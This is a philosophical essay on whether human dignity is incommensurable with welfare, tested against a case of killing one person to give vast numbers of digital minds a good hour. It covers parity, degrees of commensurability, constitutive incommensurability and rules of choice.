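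Rabinowicz (2022), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, calls persistence highly atypical, and Chang says it is not plausible in general. In the Continuum Argument, it has to hold between neighbouring worlds that differ only slightly in quality. It is hard to believe that a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of excellent lives could fail to be better than a thousand barely better ones. The test case is easier in this respect because a killing and a good hour are very different things, so people who would never accept persistence between two nearly identical qualities of life might accept it between a violation of dignity and a gain in welfare.

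### Chang's neighbourhoods of value

Chang allows persistent parity in some cases, and explains them by what she calls *neighbourhoods* of value. A neighbourhood is a distinct way in which a value can matter, and one neighbourhood need not be better or worse than another. She compares them to places to live, suggesting that Soho and the Upper West Side of New York are on a par, and that one more coffee bar on the Upper West Side would not make it better than Soho. When two neighbourhoods of value are on a par, everything in one is on a par with everything in the other.

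Some neighbourhoods have no upper limit. Chang supposes that "extremely large numbers of lower-class lives" and "vast numbers of lives-at-subsistence" are on a par. A googol lives at subsistence is still a vast number, so adding people never moves the second world into a different neighbourhood, and the two worlds remain on a par.

In other cases, quantity stops mattering once it passes a threshold, and Chang calls the neighbourhood a "quantity swamper". She compares sixty-five years of excruciating torture with seventy years of slightly milder torture. Either would leave the victim a shell of a person, and she judges the two experiences to be on a par in painfulness, however many more years of pain one adds. Intensity still matters, so a small reduction in it would make the sixty-five years less bad, though still not better than the seventy.

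A defender of dignity could adapt this idea by suggesting that "nobody is killed for the benefit of others" and "vast numbers of minds gain a little welfare" are neighbourhoods on a par. A billion and a trillion minds are both vast numbers, so going from one to the other would leave the two neighbourhoods on a par.

Swamping seems to imply that additional gains are not improvements. Chang holds that a billion lives at subsistence are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand such lives. Yet her argument against incomparability, in the same essay, assumes that a world is better if it has more people and the same quality of life. She allows for exceptions in which the value of a whole differs from the sum of its parts, but she would have to explain why this is one of them. The implication is worse in the test case, because the minds already exist. Raising *n* from a billion to two billion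 gives another billion of them a good hour and takes nothing from anyone, and it would be strange to say that this is not an improvement.

Parity can persist even if larger gains make a trade better. A trade that benefits two billion minds could be better than one that benefits one billion, while both are on a par with sparing the person. This is consistent, but it needs an explanation of why extra welfare makes one trade better than another but never makes a trade better than sparing the person. Calling the two sides neighbourhoods on a par doesn't explain this, because someone who expects the trade to be better once *n* is large enough will deny that they are on a par.

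### What persistent parity presupposes

The band of weights shows what an explanation would have to include. Let *w* be the number of good hours that, on a given permissible ranking, exactly offset the person's protection. If no number is enough, *w* is infinite. A ranking favours the trade when *n* is greater than its *w*, and the trade is better when every permissible ranking favours it.

If there are finitely many permissible rankings, and each has a finite *w*, then one of these numbers is the largest. Any *n* above it makes the trade better. So if the trade is never to be better, at least one permissible ranking must have an infinite *w*. Someone with that ranking prefers to spare the person at every value of *n*, and this is what a lexical view of dignity recommends. (The ranking need not be lexical in every detail. It could instead count each further gain for less, so that the total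 never reaches the value of the protection.)

There could also be infinitely many permissible rankings, with *w* set at a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and so on without end. Each ranking favours the trade at some *n*, but no *n* is large enough for all of them, so the trade is never better. This result doesn't require anyone to hold that a person's protection outweighs every amount of welfare.

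This version avoids lexical rankings, but it is hard to motivate because it requires every finite figure on the list to be reasonable, however enormous. Arguing that multiplying a reasonable figure by ten never makes it unreasonable uses the same reasoning that seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap. Since matter and energy can support only a finite number of minds, some figures on the list also exceed any *n* that could ever occur. People who accepted one of those figures would refuse every trade anyone could offer, just as they would if their view were lexical.

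Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) reach a related result about populations in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They show that if the permissible rankings are complete and transitive, a persistent step in the Continuum Argument requires at least one ranking to have a *threshold* at that step, a point at which a loss of quality becomes too great for any number of additional people to make up for it. The requirement disappears if the rankings can have gaps, because a person might have no preference between sparing the victim and making the trade, whatever the value of *n*. But Hájek and Rabinowicz think such a gap would itself need explaining. The natural explanation is that the person is undecided between several complete rankings, some of which would then have thresholds.

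On a lexical view of dignity, the trade is worse at every *n*. The finite version of persistent parity requires only that someone could reasonably rank the options that way and that someone else could reasonably rank them differently. An argument showing that lexical rankings are unreasonable would therefore defeat it too. And if lexical rankings are reasonable, a defender of dignity may wonder why others can reasonably reject them.

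Ordinary parity conflicts only with completeness, but persistent parity also conflicts with the Archimedean assumption, because no amount of welfare is enough to make the trade better.

Chang also objects that explaining persistence by permissible preferences requires rankings so varied that they may turn clear cases of "better" into cases of parity. Suppose a city can stop a deadly epidemic only by detaining one traveller for a day against her will. Most people would think it better to detain her. But if a permissible ranking puts even a day of her freedom above any amount of other people's welfare, detaining her is merely on a par with letting the epidemic spread. Someone who accepts persistent parity for killing would have to explain why such extreme weights are reasonable for killing but not for detention.

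Parfit asserted a lexical claim that he did not derive from imprecision alone, namely that many lives of high quality are better than any number of lives that are, in certain ways, much less good. He used imprecision to help answer the objection that such a view must have a sharp boundary, with the lives just above it infinitely more valuable than the lives just below. He thought neighbouring qualities of life could be imprecisely equal, with lexical superiority appearing only between qualities that are far apart.

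Parfit also explained why ordinary numbers can't represent value on his view. If every additional life worth living adds as much value as the last, the total has no upper limit, but on a lexical view it must stay below the value of the better lives. No real number can satisfy both conditions, so he concluded that value does not always correspond to a position on a scale. He rejected the easier solution, letting each additional life count for less, because he thought it indefensible for lives full of suffering and saw no good reason to treat good lives differently.

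Philosophers dispute whether Parfit could keep all of this. Rabinowicz argues that persistence can be explained as parity only if one gives up the Simple View, Parfit's name for the claim that every life worth living makes the world better in one way. Chang thinks a modified Simple View can survive, because extra lives may add value even when swamping prevents that value from affecting the overall comparison.

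### Almost better

Even if parity persists, it may give the victim little protection. Two options count as on a par whether permissible preferences are evenly split or nearly all favour the same option. Hájek and Rabinowicz therefore propose that commensurability comes in degrees. For example, Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable in genius, but it is a little easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, and easier still to rank him above Schumann. He was obviously a greater genius than Salieri, at least as the film *Amadeus* portrays Salieri. In their simplest model, the degree is the proportion of permissible rankings that put one thing above the other. If nearly all of them do, the first thing is *almost better*.

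To illustrate this with the band of weights, suppose there are just seven permissible rankings, with *w* equal to a thousand, ten thousand and so on up to a billion. With five million minds, four of the seven rankings favour the trade. With five hundred million, six do, and with more than a billion, all seven do. Now add an eighth ranking that puts the person's protection above every *n*. The trade is then never better, so parity persists. But at every *n* above a billion, seven of the eight rankings favour the trade, so it is almost better if seven-eighths is enough for "almost".

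Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow some rankings to count for more than others, because some may be more reasonable. If the rankings that refuse the trade at every *n* have a combined share of *s*, the share in favour of the trade approaches

1 − *s*

as *n* grows. When every *w* is finite, *s* is zero. The share in favour then approaches one, provided that the shares add up in the way that probabilities normally do. So the infinite version of persistent parity, which avoided lexical rankings, lets the trade come as close to being better as anyone likes. To keep it well short of that, lexical rankings must have a substantial share.

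Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the idea to explain why the Continuum Argument is so tempting. They imagine four populations of increasing size. The first listens to Bach, the second to Strauss, the third to the saxophonist Kenny G and the last to a local army band. Everyone agrees that the music gets worse and that at some point it becomes muzak, a loss that no number of additional listeners can make up for. But reasonable people disagree about where that point is. Suppose that these are the permissible rankings, with the best population at the top:

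| Muzak begins with the army band | Muzak begins with Kenny G | Muzak begins with Strauss |
|---|---|---|
| Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G. Yet all three put Bach above the army band. If two-thirds is enough for "almost", each population is almost better than the one before it, even though the last is worse than the first. A longer series gives larger majorities. With 101 populations and a hundred rankings that follow the same pattern, each population ranks above its predecessor in ninety-nine of the rankings.

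The case resembles Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities of voters prefer candidate A to B, B to C and C to A. "Almost better" isn't transitive either, and people who mistake it for "better" will find each step of the Continuum Argument convincing. With infinitely many rankings, some can disagree and still have a combined share of zero. But "almost better" can't require the rankings that agree to have a share of one, because it would then be transitive and the paradox would return.

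Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider this an improvement on Parfit's reply but raise two objections. The first is that if all permissible rankings except one put an option first, people plausibly ought to choose it. One can then restate the Continuum Argument in terms of which population is more choiceworthy, and "almost better" no longer stops it. The objection is at least as pressing for the test case, where people might be required to make a trade that is only almost better. Hájek and Rabinowicz could reply that a preference is reasonable if even one permissible ranking supports it, but they would then have to say what practical difference the degrees make.

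The second objection uses a different series of populations. In the first population, everyone has an excellent life. In the second, the same number of people are even better off, and many others have lives that are less good but worth living. The second seems better than the first, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson call the principle behind this judgment Dominance Addition. The third population is the same size as the second, but everyone is equally well off and total welfare is higher. The third seems better than the second. Repeating these two steps eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

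To stop the series, Hájek and Rabinowicz must hold that one of the steps is not always an improvement. Arrhenius and Stefánsson think that equalising welfare is very hard to object to, so they examine the first step. That step introduces inequality, so it could fail to be an improvement if some permissible ranking gave enormous weight to equality. The weight would have to be enormous because there is no limit to how many people's lives the step can improve.

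Such a ranking conflicts with a version of the *Pareto principle*, on which a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. Suppose that in world A a million people are at level 10. In world B, two million people are at level 11. In world C, a million people are at level 12 and another million are at level 20. B is surely at least as good as A, since it has more people, all of them are better off than anyone in A, and there is no inequality. If inequality prevents C from being better than A, then C can't be better than B either, because by transitivity C would then be better than A. But B and C have the same number of people, and everyone in C is better off than anyone in B, so the principle implies that C is better than B.

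Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider the reply that people might prefer the original population because everyone in it has a fantastic life, not because of equality. They find this unconvincing because equality is a widely recognised value, whereas no traditional theory of distribution gives special importance to everyone's life being fantastic.

The Pareto problem is less serious for dignity. The victim is far worse off if the trade goes ahead, so a view that rules out the trade at every *n* does not rank a world in which everyone is worse off higher. On this view, no number of small gains can make up for one person's very large loss, and the Pareto principle does not apply to that comparison.

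## Values that are not to be compared

Anyone who holds that no amount of welfare ever outweighs a person has to explain why. Some philosophers would answer that the two should not be weighed at all. On their view, certain goods depend on attitudes that exclude comparison, so someone who asks how much money a friendship is worth has misunderstood friendship. If dignity is like this, its defenders don't have to give it a weight, even an infinite one. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) examined two arguments of this kind, one from Joseph Raz and one from Elizabeth Anderson. Both wrote mainly about friends, family and money, so extending their arguments to killing and enslavement takes some work.

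### Money to leave a spouse

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz imagines that someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and feel indignant that anyone thought they might accept (psychologists have since studied this kind of outrage in experiments). Yet many of them would take a well-paid job that kept them away from home for a month, and would not be insulted by the offer.

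The couple lose the same month together whether one of them goes away for work or takes cash to stay away. Raz explains the different reactions by what the two choices mean. Work and companionship are both parts of a life, and people can legitimately decide how much of each to have. Taking cash to stay away treats the companionship as something for sale. Chang finds the same pattern in other choices. Many people would refuse any sum of money to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a sunken submarine. Most would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for a job that exposes them to one.

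Raz then makes the stronger claim that the refusal gets its meaning from the judgement behind it, which is that companionship and money are incommensurable. For him, this also means they are incomparable. He argues that social conventions make this judgement part of friendship and marriage, and that people who don't share it are not capable of either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations".

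Raz denies that companionship is worth more than money. If people thought a friend was worth more than money, he argues, they should be happy to buy one, and they aren't. If companionship were worth more, anyone who gave it up for money would also be acting against reason, and Raz thinks most of us, on reflection, don't see such people that way. He thinks we see them as we see people who neglect a talent for music to pursue something else, whose lives are poorer in some respects and richer in others.

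This denial is a problem for anyone who wants to model dignity on friendship. If dignity is related to welfare as companionship is related to money, the trade is neither better nor worse than sparing the person, whatever the value of *n*. Whether an agent may make the trade would then depend on the rules for choosing between incommensurable options. Raz's tolerance of people who choose money over companionship suggests that these rules might be lenient.

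### What friends have to believe

Chang grants, for the sake of argument, that refusal and indignation are part of friendship, but she denies that friends must also believe that friendship and money are incomparable. Suppose someone has to choose between a friendship and a dollar. A person who would sell the friendship doesn't know what friendship is, but a person who keeps it because she judges it to be worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend. Many people have never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable, and it would be strange if deciding that they are showed that these people had never had friends.

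The belief that friendship and money are incomparable also doesn't seem to express what Raz wants it to. Incomparability is symmetrical, so the belief can't express a higher regard for friends than for money. Similarly, someone who considers a legal and a musical career incomparable shows no special reverence for music.

Chang thinks people's unwillingness to buy friends may only reflect the fact that nobody can, because friendship needs real care for the other person, which takes time to develop. She imagines God offering to take your yacht and, in return, change the past so that you and someone else have long been friends. A lonely yacht owner would do well to accept. Chang would also happily give up her toaster oven in exchange for a human life, and few people would think less of her for it. This suggests that people object to selling the higher good but have no general objection to comparing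 it with a lower one.

Raz was aware that a ranking could explain the refusals. Someone might think it best to avoid any direct exchange, second best to have the friendship and third best to have the money. Such a person would neither buy nor sell friendship. Raz replied that this ranking doesn't capture how people value their friends, since most people see no error in a life devoted to money. Chang answers that there sometimes is an error, as when someone who has the necessities but no close relationships pursues luxuries, though she is just as likely to succeed in making friends.

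Finally, a belief that friends must hold could still be false. As Chang argues in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, nobody can coherently think "I falsely believe this", but people do have false beliefs. Similarly, friends might be unable to judge that friendship and money are comparable even if the two are comparable. Chang also suggests that people might owe it to a friend to treat the two as incomparable when someone offers them money, even if they accept in a philosophical discussion that the two can be compared. A defender of dignity could likewise say that we owe it to a person not to calculate what others would gain from killing him. This idea is attractive, but it protects the person through a duty that would apply even if the calculation had a correct answer.

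### The dying mother and the friend

Anderson's argument starts from a pragmatic theory of value. On her account, calling something good means roughly that it is rational to take a favourable attitude to it, such as love, respect or awe. Judgements about which of two goods is better have to serve some practical purpose. If there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, the judgement that one is better has no truth value, and Anderson concludes that the goods are incommensurable.

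Anderson thinks that some comparisons are tedious, such as a ranking of every work of art by its aesthetic value. Others get in the way of spontaneity, as when someone with a free Sunday afternoon would do better to follow a whim. Her most interesting example is a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that in ordinary moral thinking, the woman would consider what she owes her mother and what she owes her friend, rather than which of the two has more value, because they are valuable in different ways. Such goods have a "status" rather than a "weight", which means that people should give each good its due instead of adding up values to find the largest total.

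Anderson's view suits dignity better than Raz's argument does. An agent facing the test case would ask what she owes the potential victim, and the answer might be that she must not kill him. She would also ask what she owes the digital minds, and this might not include a good hour obtained by killing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Anderson's view is one of indeterminacy, because it implies that the claim that one good is better than the other is neither true nor false. Ordinary vagueness about a person's weight no longer affects the comparison once *n* is large enough, but Anderson's indeterminacy may not go away, since a comparison that has no point at a thousand minds may have no point at a trillion.

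Chang replies that even silly comparisons can be useful. Nobody needs to know in the abstract whether a piece of doggerel is better than some subway graffiti, but the judge of a youth art competition might. A charity that can fund either a Bach concerto or the display of a Picasso nude has reason to ask which has greater artistic merit, even if other things matter too. If every pair of goods could come up in such a choice, Anderson's principle would never make any goods incomparable. A diner can also choose between chocolate cake and passion fruit mousse on a whim and still have a good reason to compare their nutritional content.

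Some choices involving human life also seem to make comparison unavoidable. Chang asks how the Ford Motor Company should have evaluated competing designs for its Pinto if one saved $100 million but made deaths significantly more likely. Anderson could reasonably say that Ford should have asked what it owed its customers. But no car is perfectly safe, and it is hard to say how much safety a company owes people without considering what the safety costs. A defender of dignity can reply that imposing a risk is different from killing someone deliberately. The ban on comparison would then apply only to certain ways of treating people, not to every decision about their lives.

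Chang also thinks that the example of the mother and the friend relies on a false picture of comparison. Anderson assumes that comparable goods must share a unit, and that people who compare goods must maximise something. But goods can be comparable without a common unit, and people can compare options without believing they must always choose the best. Even if Anderson is right about how to deliberate when a mother's life is at stake, the two goods may still be comparable.

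The comparison also seems to have an obvious purpose in the test case, because somebody has to decide whether to make the trade. Anderson could answer that a principle of obligation already settles the decision. But then the principle alone protects the victim, and it would do so even if the comparison had a true answer.

### Refusing to price a person

A stronger argument for dignity can combine elements of both views. On this argument, to regard someone as a person is already to refuse to put a price on him. An agent who names the gain for which she would kill her neighbour, however enormous, is treating him as something that gain could replace. She may still compare people in other ways. *Dignity at the Limit*, an essay on Kant's idea of incommensurable worth, gives the example of a customer who ranks a dishonest car mechanic last. She does him no wrong as long as she doesn't treat his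 usefulness as his whole value. The agent may also support a limited budget for sea rescue, if Raz is right that indirect trade-offs have a different meaning. And although people can choose to live without friends, they owe everyone recognition as a person.

Arthur Schopenhauer argued that "absolute worth" is a contradiction in terms, because a thing has worth only in comparison with other things or for some purpose. Chang's requirement that every comparison be made in some respect raises a similar question, since it is not obvious in what respect dignity is supposed to be above all price. Some defenders answer that dignity is a basic moral fact that needs no explanation, an answer that *Dignity at the Limit* would accept only as a last resort. A better answer may be that dignity determines how people should respond to a person, and is not an amount of anything. David Velleman, whom Walden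 (2020) quotes in *Incomparable Numbers*, attributes this view to Kant. According to Velleman, all persons have the same value, but comparing them is not a proper response to that value.

Walden agrees but wants an argument. He says Anderson's reasons don't help when a rescuer has to choose between people in danger, because comparing their value is not pointless, the choice should not be made on a whim, and the values are of exactly the same kind. He starts instead with two friends planning an afternoon's sail. They can ask whether Captain Bligh would be a better sailing partner in general, but it makes no sense to ask whether he would be better for *their* sail, because a trip with Bligh would be a different trip.

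Walden thinks that moral reasoning also has fixed participants, the members of the moral community, who hold one another to account. Suppose Helen wants to borrow Greg's car without permission to take her aunt to hospital. To decide whether she may, she must imagine answering to Greg, and nobody else can take his place. Comparing the value of two things, such as myrrh and frankincense, means accepting a principle about when to exchange them. Such a principle presupposes that someone could end up without one of them. But Helen's moral reasoning presupposes that Greg takes part. Walden concludes that she can't compare Greg's value with anything else's while she reasons morally. This rules out even the claims that two people are equally valuable and that a person is more valuable than a rock.

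The argument seems to infer too quickly that, because Greg takes part in the reasoning, he must be present in every outcome Helen considers. A dying patient can help his family decide what they will do after his death. Walden discusses sailors who plan for a shipmate's death, and replies that they are deliberating about a different activity, the voyage the survivors would make. This reply is less convincing for moral reasoning, because a potential victim can object now to a plan that would leave the world without him, and Helen has to imagine that world to understand his objection.

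If Walden's argument succeeds, nobody reasoning morally may say that *n* good hours outweigh the victim, or that the victim outweighs them, however large *n* is. He allows that comparisons between persons and other things may be true, and says his thesis rules out kinds of reasoning but does not directly rule out any act. So the world with the trade might still be better, and some other argument might permit or even require the trade. Walden also sketches a broader thesis that excludes such comparisons from all evaluative reasoning. It relies on the idea that all rational beings legislate values together, an idea he does not try to defend.

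Moving from money to welfare raises a further difficulty. Chang explains that "money" in the arguments about friendship stands for consumer goods such as cars, cruises and fine meals, not for a million dollars that would pay for an operation to save one's mother. Digital welfare is not a consumer good in this sense, because each unit makes some mind's life go better. Someone who refuses a bribe to kill shows respect for the victim and insults nobody, but someone who refuses even to consider what a trillion minds would gain may be failing to respect those minds.

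### A small indignity and an immense gain

The refusal to compare is least plausible when very little dignity is at stake. In her *Introduction*, Chang calls an exceptionally poor instance of a value *nominal* and an exceptionally fine one *notable*. A nominal instance of a higher value can be worse than a notable instance of a lower one. Chang imagines a distant friendship with her local butcher, limited to slightly forced pleasantries when she buys beef. The friendship has some value, but she thinks it is clearly not better than a million dollars' worth of consumer goods. She also doubts that the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public is better than a billion dollars' worth.

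Suppose a clerk keeps calling a man by his queue number after he has asked her to use his name. This is a real but minor indignity. If it somehow gave a trillion digital minds a good hour each, most people would probably say the gain mattered more. They would be comparing dignity with welfare, and the comparison would not seem confused or improper. So the fact that dignity and welfare are different kinds of value does not by itself make them incomparable in every case.

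A defender could reserve the word "dignity" for what killing, enslavement and torture violate, and call the clerk's behaviour mere rudeness. She would then need to say where rudeness ends and why comparison becomes improper there. Refusing to trade people off against other goods doesn't answer this, because a clerk who would humiliate someone for a large enough gain also seems to make such a trade. The defender could instead insist that even the minor indignity is beyond comparison, but few people would refuse a trillion good hours to prevent it.

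The objection relies on comparing a nominal instance of one value with a notable instance of another, so it does not cover the test case, in which the violation of dignity is as grave as the gain is large. A killing could still be incomparable with any amount of welfare even if a minor indignity is not.

Chang proposes *emphatic* betterness as an alternative to incomparability. One particular good is emphatically better than another if it would remain better however much more of the same kind were added to the other. A close friendship may be emphatically better than a million dollars, while the friendship with the butcher is not. Sparing someone's life could likewise be emphatically better than a good hour for each of *n* minds, whereas sparing someone a minor indignity would not be. No value of *n* would then make the killing better, and dignity would rank above welfare. But this describes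 the ranking that dignity's defenders want without arguing for it. Defenders who accept Chang's account also have to give up the idea that comparing the two is itself the offence.

### Agents outside the practice

Raz says that people who consider money more important than friends are "neither mistaken nor do they commit a wrong", as long as they realise that they can't have friends. Chang objects that friendship and money would then be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, with no further fact about which of them is right. This may be tolerable for friendship, because much of the harm falls on the people who reject it, but when an agent rejects dignity, the harm falls on the victim. If respect for persons were a practice of the kind Raz describes, a digital mind that had never taken part in it could weigh a human life against *n* good hours without making any mistake, and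 so could a slaveholder in a society whose conventions allowed slavery.

Anderson's account can apply to such agents, because it concerns what it is rational to value and not which practices someone has joined. A digital mind that saw no reason to respect people would overlook a reason that applied to it. But this holds only if respect for persons is rational for every agent, including one whose attitudes are nothing like ours. That claim would need a separate argument.

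On Walden's account, whether moral reasoning can appeal to comparisons of a being's value depends on whether that being belongs to the moral community. A digital mind that could make complaints and answer other people's would presumably be a member, so neither it nor the other members could appeal to comparisons of one another's value in their moral reasoning. A mind that had enjoyable experiences but could not hold anyone to account might not be a member, and the same might be true of a human infant. Walden leaves the boundaries of the community open, but defenders of human dignity can't easily do so, because they want dignity to cover every human being, whatever their abilities.

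Walden says that when Helen compares the value of the people she might rescue, her reasoning is "simply not moral". He could say the same of a digital mind that calculated how many good hours a killing would produce. The mind could accept this description and go on calculating, unless it had an independent reason to care about reasoning morally.

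## Does incommensurability forbid the trade or only permit refusing it?

Suppose that dignity and welfare are incommensurable in the test case at every value of *n*. Then the trade is never better or worse than sparing the person. An agent still has to do one or the other, but she cannot decide by picking the better outcome, so she needs a rule of choice. Philosophers have proposed several.

### Choosing when neither option is better

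Under *optimisation*, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. Under *maximisation*, as the economist Amartya Sen uses the word, the chosen option only has to be no worse than any alternative. The two rules give the same results if the ranking is complete. They differ over incommensurable options, because neither option is at least as good as the other and neither is worse.

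Chang defends another rule, *comparativism*, on which a choice can be justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. Parity is a positive relation, so an agent may be justified in choosing either of two options that are on a par. If the options are incomparable, she can't be justified in choosing either.

| Rule | If the two options are on a par | If the two options are incomparable |
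|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Neither choice is justified | Neither choice is justified |
| Maximisation | Either choice is justified | Either choice is justified |
| Comparativism | Either choice may be justified | Neither choice is justified |

In every row, killing the person and sparing him receive the same verdict, because incommensurability is symmetrical and these rules depend only on how the options compare.

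Optimisation never justifies the trade, but it never justifies refusing it either, so it protects the person less than it may seem to. If acting without justification is always wrong, the agent does wrong either way and has no particular reason to choose the wrong that leaves the person alive. If it isn't always wrong, the trade may be permissible.

In Chang's terms, people *choose* when they have most reason to take one option. When two options are equally good, like identical tins of soup, people *pick* one and are justified in taking either. When options are incomparable, reasons can't guide them any further, and they can only *plump* for one. Chang compares plumping to Jean-Paul Sartre's radical freedom, in which a person selects a way of being without guidance from reasons or values. Someone who plumps for killing would have no justification, but would not be acting against the balance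 of reasons, because incomparable options have no such balance.

Raz holds that reasons often make several options eligible without ranking them, and that the agent then chooses between them by will. He welcomes this, because a person who always had most reason to do one thing would have little to decide. The account is appealing when someone is choosing between law and music, but in the test case it allows an agent who finds both options eligible to choose to kill someone.

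Chang objects that maximisation, on which an option is justified if no alternative is better, is less attractive than it looks. She thinks that incomparable options were never in competition, so being unbeaten does not justify them. She suspects that people who find maximisation natural are thinking of systems of rules with a limited scope. The rules of chess do not cover hairstyles, so any haircut is acceptable as far as chess is concerned. Practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so nothing can be acceptable to it by default. A defender of maximisation could answer that chess gives no reason for any haircut, whereas there are weighty reasons both for sparing the person and for giving a trillion minds a good hour. On either view the two options have the same status, both justified or both not, and a defender of dignity wanted a difference between them.

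Some philosophers think that people may settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Someone who took this view could say that a world in which nobody is killed is good enough, and refuse the trade without comparing it with anything. That would justify refusing the trade, but it would not show that accepting it is wrong.

### How permitted steps add up to a loss

Maximisation has a further difficulty, which appears when choices come one after another. Imagine three people and a large population of digital minds. Let the first number in each pair be how many of the three people are free, and the second be how many billions of good hours the minds have gained or lost since the start. Suppose that two outcomes are incommensurable whenever each is ahead on one count. An agent then moves through three outcomes:

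(3, 0) → (1, 10) → (2, −1)

At first all three people are free. The agent enslaves two of them, and the minds gain ten billion good hours. She then frees one of the two, and the minds lose eleven billion. The outcomes before and after each step are incommensurable, so maximisation permits both steps. But one person is now a slave and the minds have a billion fewer good hours than at the start, so the last outcome is worse than the first in both dignity and welfare. If the agent could have chosen among all three outcomes at once, maximisation would have forbidden the last, because the first is better.

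The loss can also repeat. Suppose someone offers to restore the original state of affairs for a fee of half a billion good hours. The result, (3, −0.5), is better than (2, −1) on both counts, so the agent ought to pay. She is now back where she started, less the fee, and can go round again. After a second round, the minds are a billion hours down, and two people have spent another period in slavery that the numbers don't record. (A related puzzle, opaque sweetening, arises when the outcomes are uncertain.)

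The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, most of them designed for Raz's careers. Someone who keeps switching between law and music never has either career, because both take years of commitment. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that succeeding in a career may require a person to come to favour the reasons for it, so the attractions of law may no longer apply to a committed musician as they did before she chose. This makes sense for careers but applies poorly to the enslaved people. An agent who came to care more about the minds' good hours after the first step would stop switching, but two people would remain slaves.

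John Broome, who doubts that anything is incommensurable, replies without appealing to commitment. He suggests that someone who chooses law over a good musical career has also chosen law over any worse musical career. So when a worse one comes along, she has already rejected it and should stay in law. She may still change her mind, even if she loses something by it, as long as she repudiates her earlier decision. Endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling.

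By the same reasoning, an agent who preferred (1, 10) to (3, 0) has also preferred it to (2, −1), which is worse than (3, 0). She should therefore keep both slaves or disown the decision to enslave them. Most defenders of dignity would want her to disown it, and think that freeing one person was the first decent thing she had done, even though it lost eleven billion good hours. They object to the initial enslavement, which Broome's reply does not address.

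Chang's reply distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts such as the salary a career pays, from *will-based* reasons, which come from a person's own commitment. When two options are on a par and the given reasons can't settle the choice, she thinks people can create a new reason to take one option by committing to it. That reason still applies when the same choice comes up again, which prevents the costly cycle.

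An agent could use this power to protect the person. If she committed herself to him, she would have most reason to spare him, and this would remain true as *n* increased. But she could equally commit herself to the digital minds, and then she would have most reason to make the trade and kill him, which before was merely permitted. Chang could reply that moral reasons are given reasons and settle the matter before the will plays any part. If so, the two options were never on a par for the purposes of the agent's choice, and something other than parity protects the person.

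### Choosing on other people's behalf

Someone who chooses a career mostly bears the consequences herself, but in the test case they fall on somebody else. A justification that is enough for a career choice may therefore be too weak for the test case. Boot makes this point about public decisions in *Problems of Incommensurability*, using a hospital budget as his example.

Five hundred patients have a serious form of a disease and five hundred have a milder form, but the hospital has the budget to treat only five hundred people. Treatment gains one quality-adjusted life year, a unit combining length and quality of life, for each serious case and two for each milder case. The hospital can therefore gain five hundred of these life years by treating the patients in greatest need, or a thousand by treating the others. Boot thinks that neither policy is better, and that this would still be true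 if the second gained two thousand. He infers that the two policies were never even roughly equal. He cites a survey by Erik Nord in which the weight people gave to helping the worst-off patients varied by a factor of seventy.

Boot accepts that it is rationally permissible to choose an option that is no worse than the alternative. But this is only a partial justification, because the same could be said for the other option, and the patients who go without treatment deserve a reason why the hospital chose one group *rather than* the other. He says that whichever policy the hospital adopts will have an "ethical deficit". A judge faced with two such claims can't pick one arbitrarily, because it matters a great deal which she honours. Boot thinks tossing a coin would be no better, because important claims of justice call for reasons. He also rejects majority voting, which would let majorities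 override minorities' claims. This worry is especially serious in the test case, where a trillion beneficiaries might outvote one potential victim.

On Boot's view, a government would lack a complete justification whether it made the trade or refused it. A government that refused would be acting against the minds' interests without being able to say that the person's interests outweighed them.

His account also applies to fewer cases than a defender of dignity might hope. It requires that neither value be definitely more important than the other. Boot ranks a society with basic liberties and sufficient wealth above a richer society without those liberties, because he thinks basic liberty matters more than wealth beyond what is sufficient. Someone who says the same about dignity and welfare is ranking them, and Boot treats a strict priority of one value over another as a separate solution.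 He also requires that the differences on both sides be significant, and allows that a substantial amount of one value might be insignificant beside a very large amount of another. If a killing could be insignificant beside enough good hours, the options would become comparable again when *n* was large, and the trade might then be better.

### A prohibition that stands until something outweighs it

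The hospital has no neutral option, because half the patients will go untreated whatever it does. The test case seems different. If the agent does nothing, nobody is killed or enslaved, and the minds keep what they already have. It is natural to think that the person who wants to interfere has to provide the justification, and this suggests an argument from incommensurability to a real prohibition:

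1. Killing someone is wrong unless the good it does outweighs the reasons against it.
2. A good outweighs those reasons only if it makes killing the better option.
3. Because the goods are incommensurable, no value of *n* makes killing the better option.
4. Therefore, killing the person is wrong at every value of *n*.

The conclusion follows, and it is stronger than any the rules of choice could support, because it forbids the trade rather than merely permitting us to refuse it. The argument depends partly on incommensurability, which supplies the third premise. Because nothing ever outweighs this prohibition, it cannot give way when enough is at stake, as an ordinary one might.

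But the first premise alone determines which side the argument favors. Suppose we began instead with a duty to provide immense benefits unless the cost outweighs them. If the victim's life and the benefits are incommensurable, the cost never outweighs them, so the agent must kill him. Both arguments make the same claim about value but reach opposite conclusions because they place the burden of proof on different people.

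Defenders of dignity have a good case for treating it as a constraint on the person who would kill. The victim has a claim not to be killed, whereas the minds seem to have no claim to a benefit that can only come from killing him. The inviolability of persons might explain this difference, but incommensurability alone does not. An agent who already accepted a duty to spare the person whatever the consequences would not need incommensurability to rule out killing him.

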